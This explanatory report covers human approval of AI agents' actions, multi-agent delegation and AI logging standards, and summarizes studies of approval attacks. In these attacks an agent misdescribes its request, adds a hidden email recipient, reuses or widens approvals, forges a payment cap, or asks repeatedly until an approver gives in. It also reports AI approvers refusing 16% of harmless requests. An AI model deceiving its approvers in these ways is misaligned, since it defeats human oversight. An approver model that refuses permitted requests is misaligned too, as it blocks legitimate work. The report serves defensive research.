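Many systems require a person to approve an agent's risky actions. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that this protects anyone only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval is bound to the exact action that follows. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code a customer enters to be tied to the amount and payee she sees.

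They built a system called ASU to meet both conditions. It works as follows.

1. The agent sends its request to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot alter.
2. The gateway turns the request into a standard description that includes every recipient, amount and other detail, and computes its hash.
3. It builds a card from that description and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
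4. If the user approves, her phone signs a message that includes the hash and a number for this approval.
5. The gateway carries out the stored request, once. If the agent now sends different details, the gateway refuses.

In simulations, the researchers tried changing a request after approval, using an approval twice, and extending it to a new recipient. All three succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session in general, but never against ASU.

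Binding does not help if the user misunderstands what she is approving, so the display also matters. In 609 simulated cases, the agent described a harmless action while requesting a harmful one. A simulated approver who compared the display with the task let through 54% of the attacks when the agent wrote the description, and 3% when the gateway built the card. For a simulated approver who believed whatever the agent wrote, the card alone made no difference, but removing the agent's explanation as well cut the attacks' success rate from 54% to 5%.

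Some companies let AI models approve other agents' requests, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models in that role. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. In one case, an agent was asked to send a report to the user's boss and added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description but rejected it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

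The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals happened because the test cards contained dummy text in place of a real message. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. No people took part in any of these tests, so the results do not show how often a treasurer would notice a wrong recipient.

The phone made no measurable difference compared with a trustworthy display on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments included an attack on that display, the kind of attack a separate device protects against. The device's signature also lets an outsider check the approval later.

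Even an accurate card would not be enough for the grant. It would list the payee and the amount but not the survey, because a payment request doesn't include the survey. The treasurer could read every line, approve and still pay too early. The gateway would need to fetch the committee's signed decision itself and show its conditions beside the payment. If the agent supplied that text, it could pass on the notetaker's incomplete sentence.

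### Ten agent runtimes

Kodathala and colleagues also examined how ten runtimes, software packages for building and running agents, handle approvals. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth.

- **Binding:** They could measure this in eight runtimes. In four, someone other than the approver could change what the agent did after the approval. Three prevented this, and one did so only partly.
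- **Single use:** In five runtimes, an approval worked again if someone restored the program to an earlier state.
- **Number of requests:** None of the seven runtimes they could test limited how many approvals an agent could ask for. In five of them, a single step by the model produced 20 requests.
- **Records:** From their reading of the code and documentation, none produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes stored approvals as unsigned yes-or-no values.

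The last finding matters most to anyone who has to reconstruct a decision. An "approved: yes" entry does not prove who approved the action. If the details could have changed afterwards, it also does not prove what they approved.

The audit covers the built-in approval features, and a careful developer can add the protections they lack. It leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. The researchers wrote manual test procedures for these three tools but did not run them.

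### Delegation over several steps

An approval can become broader as it passes through several agents. Surapani and colleagues explain that each agent may shorten or reword the task for the next one, until the last agent acts with a valid credential but without the limits of the original request.

In *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) pass an invented medical reimbursement request from a client to a patient's agent, then to a hospital's agent and finally to an insurer's agent. At each step, software separately checks who sent the current message and what authority the sender has inherited from earlier steps. The experiment tests this software, so it does not measure how language models behave.

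The software rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering, including false senders, altered amounts and reused approvals. In the fifteenth, the researchers added the power to approve the reimbursement to what the patient's agent passed to the hospital's agent. The software accepted this because it checked only that the right participants appeared in the right order. It did not check that the authority at each step fitted within the authority at the step before:

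S_(i+1) ⊆ S_i

Here S_i is the set of actions that agent i may take, and ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second.

The same rule applies to the dropped survey condition. "Pay once the survey is done" permits fewer actions than "pay", so a relay that drops the condition widens the authority it passes on. Software could reject the shorter version automatically, but only if the committee had stored the condition in a form that software can compare. If the condition is recorded only as a sentence in ordinary minutes, a person has to notice that it is missing.

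All participants that created or checked the record of authority shared one secret key, and a further experiment exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The researchers had the hospital's agent raise the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000 and compute a new code with that key, and the insurer's software accepted the result. A valid shared-key code shows only that somebody with the key produced it. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original signature throughout the chain, or using permissions that each agent can restrict but not expand.

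A single organization could impose such a design on all its agents. But no participant has this power when several organizations deploy agents in a shared environment, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. The hospital and the insurer would have to agree on who may sign and what counts as a wider permission.

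Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The full set of checks took a median of about 5 milliseconds on one computer, not counting network delays, and the messages with all the security data came to 3.9 kilobytes.

### The cost of asking too often

Asking the responsible person every time avoids relying on relayed approvals, but it can make people less careful. OpenAI warns that too many requests for trivial actions can teach users to confirm everything automatically. Surapani and colleagues add that tired users may grant broad permissions just to stop the questions. Asking too rarely is also risky, because an old approval may remain in force after the task has changed or ended.

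Repeated requests also give an attacker more chances. Suppose the treasurer refuses nine out of ten improper requests, and her decisions are independent. An agent that asks three times has a 27% chance of getting one approved (1 − 0.9³), and one that asks 20 times has an 88% chance. ASU therefore blocks an agent after three refusals. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, repeated requests still eventually succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 100% without limits.

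They also simulated approvers who become less careful with each request in a session.

| When the system asks | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Never | 62% |
| Before every action | 35% |
| Only for amounts and new payees | 31% |

Asking for approval selectively did slightly better than asking every time. Of the 31 percentage points of remaining attacks, 25 came from actions for which the system no longer asked. The researchers chose the rate at which their approvers tire, and a different rate can change how the policies rank, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

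Letting users approve similar future requests in advance reduces the number of questions, but its effect on attacks depends on how carefully the user reads. In the simulations, this option cut the rate of one kind of attack from 20% to zero for an approver who read the main details of each card. It raised the rate from 30% to 70% for an approver who often approved without reading, because one careless click then covered several later actions.

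Surapani and colleagues recommend matching the check to the risk of the action. An agent could read documents without asking, software could check moderately risky actions against fixed rules, and a person would approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. A committee that pays a few dozen grants a year can easily have its treasurer confirm each one. A purchasing department with thousands of small invoices would need fixed rules for most of them and would ask a person only about new payees, large sums and payments with conditions.

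## What laws and standards require to be recorded

A treasurer can check a payment against the committee's decision only if somebody has kept a full record of that decision. Some laws require organizations to keep records of how they use AI, but most cover only certain uses, such as policing or hiring. Standards bodies are writing more detailed rules. Most were still drafts in autumn 2026, and a committee has no legal duty to follow them.

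### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The logging and oversight duties in the EU AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. According to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Annex I covers AI in products, such as medical devices, that must already meet EU safety laws.

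Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text of the logging duty, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". The logs must help people to identify risks and major changes, to monitor the system after its release and to supervise its operation. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, has a list of minimum fields:

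- when each use started and ended
- the database the system searched
- the input that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. Article 12 also does not require the log to be protected from the company that writes it. As adopted in 2024, Articles 19 and 26 require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

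Even if Article 12 applied to the grant committee's notetaker, the log it requires might not have exposed the missing condition. The log could show the time of the meeting, the model's version and any software errors, but it would not list the omission as an error. Someone could find the condition only if the provider had also chosen to log the transcript.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. An officer who knew that summaries often omit conditions might go back to the recording and find the one omitted here. But awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since people in the road-sign experiment were misled whether or not they knew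 AI had written the summary.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The European Union has now set these dates:

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | From 2 August 2028 |
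| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly from that date |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

### Why an ordinary notetaker may fall outside

Taking minutes is not in itself one of the uses listed in Annex III, so an ordinary meeting notetaker may never have to meet these duties. Article 6(3) also exempts some systems in listed areas that do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a person's assessment. According to the law firm Freshfields, the provider itself declares that its system qualifies for the exemption.

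The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, would limit this exemption. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a tool loses the exemption when it is part of a larger system, such as a system of agents, whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual.

If a council used a notetaker and an agent to decide who receives an essential benefit, the notetaker might count as high-risk because the agent acts on its summaries. The same software would probably fall outside Annex III if a committee used it to decide which local organizations to fund.

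A separate duty, in Article 50(2), could apply to more notetakers. It requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text to mark that text in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty exempts tools that do not substantially alter the user's input, and a notetaker's provider might argue that a summary qualifies. If the mark survived copying, the purchasing agent's software could have detected that a model wrote "The committee approved the grant", but the mark would not have supplied the condition.

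### The ISO/IEC and European drafts on logging

Two unfinished standards would give providers more detail about logs. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common logging capabilities and a model for organizing the information, according to the scope summary in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The standard was at the final-draft stage in September 2026. The catalogue entry for the European version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, gives a publication date of 14 June 2027, less than six months before the Annex III duties begin.

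The European standard, prEN 18229-1, is more closely tied to Article 12. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has clauses on choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice, and storing and protecting the logs. It lists ISO/IEC 24970 among the documents its requirements depend on. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, stressed in June that neither standard was final. The European one was still under approval in late September.

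VDE, a German technical association, says the European standard is intended to be harmonized under the AI Act. Providers that follow a harmonized standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

VDE also says that providers would use risk management to identify the events they need to log. Whether the log revealed the missing condition would therefore depend on which risks the notetaker's provider had considered. A provider that treated lost conditions as a risk might keep each transcript with its summary so that a reviewer could compare them. If the provider considered only crashes and security breaches, its log could record all of those events correctly without helping a reviewer find the missing condition.

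A companion draft deals with human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 7 October.

### The IETF draft on agent identity

The draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could identify AI agents and control what they may do. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft and replaced it in September with AIMS, which is also unfinished.

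In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues require tamper-evident audit records with at least seven kinds of information. For the grant payment, the records might look like this.

| Required information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Authenticated identity of the agent | Purchasing agent |
| Person or system it acted for, if any | Treasurer |
| Resource or tool | Payment service |
| Action requested and authorization decision | Pay; allowed |
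| Time and a number that links related records | 15:42, request 8107 |
| Risk assessment that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Any withdrawal of access or corrective step, and its cause | None |

These entries would help an investigator establish which agent paid and on whose authority, but they omit the survey condition, the amount and the payee. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* identifies the same gap in AIMS and contrasts it with guidance from OWASP, a software-security organization, which asks developers to log details such as a message's recipient.

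The draft's rule on approvals could have been more useful than its log. As with the March emails, the agent needs permission from an authorization server, even if someone has clicked "approve" in the agent's own interface. A notetaker's sentence is even weaker evidence than a click, so the purchasing agent would have needed that permission before it paid. However, a standing permission to pay every approved grant would have let the same mistake through, unless the committee had written the condition into it.

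A separate IETF draft proposes an audit architecture in which the participants generate their own records. The records are meant to link what the user wanted with what each agent delegated, was authorized to do and did. In the grant case, an auditor could compare a record of the committee's instruction with the agent's request, as long as the instruction came from the motion rather than the notetaker's summary.

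### The NIST drafts

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines two relevant drafts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2026. The July draft, AI 300-1, has templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves whole AI systems to future work. The notetaker's template and the check that allows or blocks an agent's payment are parts of the system, so the draft defines no fields for them. A company could document its model fully without revealing that its minutes template had no place to record conditions.

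The August draft on evaluating AI, AI 200-2, cautions that benchmarks often measure proxies for the quality of interest. An overall completeness score for meeting summaries is one such proxy. Following the draft might prompt a buyer to test conditions separately, but it would not create a record of what this committee decided.

Yue Zhao, first author on the paper *Auditable Claims*, has asked NIST to include a question about what determines whether an action a model requests takes effect. Zhao and colleagues also want standards to name a second writer for each class of consequential action. In the case of the grant, a payment service would be a good second writer for the payment, but only the committee's own records could supply the condition.

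### Guidance on AI-drafted minutes

Rules for boards and archives are more relevant to the original mistake because they cover the minutes themselves. In 2025, two Australian governance bodies updated their joint statement on board minutes to cover AI. Doherty, Evans and colleagues (2025) summarize the statement for the law firm MinterEllison in *AICD and Governance Institute*.

Companies may use AI to draft minutes, but directors (particularly the chair) and experienced staff should review the draft. The company also needs to enter the approved text in a minute book with the chair's signature. Even a complete cloud recording does not meet this duty.

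Doherty and colleagues warn that a model may rely on the board papers, including management's recommendation, more than on what directors said. If the grant committee's papers recommended approval without a survey, the AI could reproduce the recommendation and miss the condition added during the meeting. They suggest companies consider taking manual minutes as a backup. Of the measures in this guidance, manual minutes would have been the most likely to expose the error, provided someone compared the two versions before anyone paid.

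They also recommend training directors to help the AI by communicating and chairing clearly, though the same training could teach them the kind of manipulation that Evron and Schneier expect.

Public archives emphasize keeping AI material more. State Records of South Australia advises agencies to check AI output, declare when they have used AI to create a document, and keep official records of AI-generated content and decisions in compliant systems. Janine Silvestri, who manages information governance there, has seen AI transcripts with events in an order she knew was wrong.

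If the summary had carried a declaration of AI use, the purchasing agent's operator would have known to treat it with caution, but a reader would still need the recording to find the condition. A voluntary scheme from an international working group of library and archive practitioners could help connect the summary to the recording, as long as the recording still exists. The scheme, Transcript Provenance Metadata Elements, came out in July (NISO, 2026) and records how people or AI systems derived a transcript from original media.

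### Laws on AI-written police reports

California has the clearest legal requirement to keep AI drafts. Under Senate Bill 524, in force since January 2026, police departments must keep the first AI draft of a report for as long as they keep the official report. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign it to confirm that they reviewed it. The department must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used to create the report.

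Utah's Senate Bill 180, passed in 2025, requires a disclosure and a certification that the author checked the report for accuracy. It does not require the department to keep the first draft.

If California's rule applied to the grant committee, the saved draft would read "The committee approved the grant." That would show that the clerk hadn't deleted the condition, but nobody could tell from the draft that there had been one. The audit trail would be more useful, because it would lead an investigator to the recording. Utah's certification would help only if the clerk remembered the condition or checked the recording before signing.

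### The dispute over keeping recordings and drafts

Archivists want agencies to be able to investigate when something goes wrong, while lawyers for companies worry about who else will obtain the records. Doherty and colleagues warn that the other side in a lawsuit can demand any recording or transcript a company has kept, and that a court may admit it as evidence. Disclosing legal advice to an AI provider could endanger privilege, the right to keep that advice confidential. Directors may speak less freely, and a security breach could expose personal information. Concerns like these support Clifford Chance's advice to delete AI-generated material after approval.

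Most of the risk in recording a meeting comes from legal advice and personal cases, while the wording of a motion and the vote on it will often end up in the minutes anyway. A committee could switch off the notetaker for confidential advice and record the rest. It could also keep only short clips of each motion and vote. The clips would settle disputes about wording, but they could not prove that the minutes include every motion, because whoever chose the clips could have missed one.

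Deleting everything at approval also carries a legal risk. If the applicant later claimed that the grant had no condition, and the minutes supported that claim, the committee might have only its members' memories to contradict them. A recording can embarrass a board, but it can also protect it, and a dissenting member may need it to show that she objected.

Approval is also an awkward time to delete the source, because mistakes often surface when someone acts on a decision. For the grant, it would be better to keep the recording until the survey is complete, the money has gone out and the time for challenging the decision has passed. The committee should adopt that rule before the meeting, so that nobody can choose a deletion date to suit one side. It should also suspend deletion if a dispute begins.
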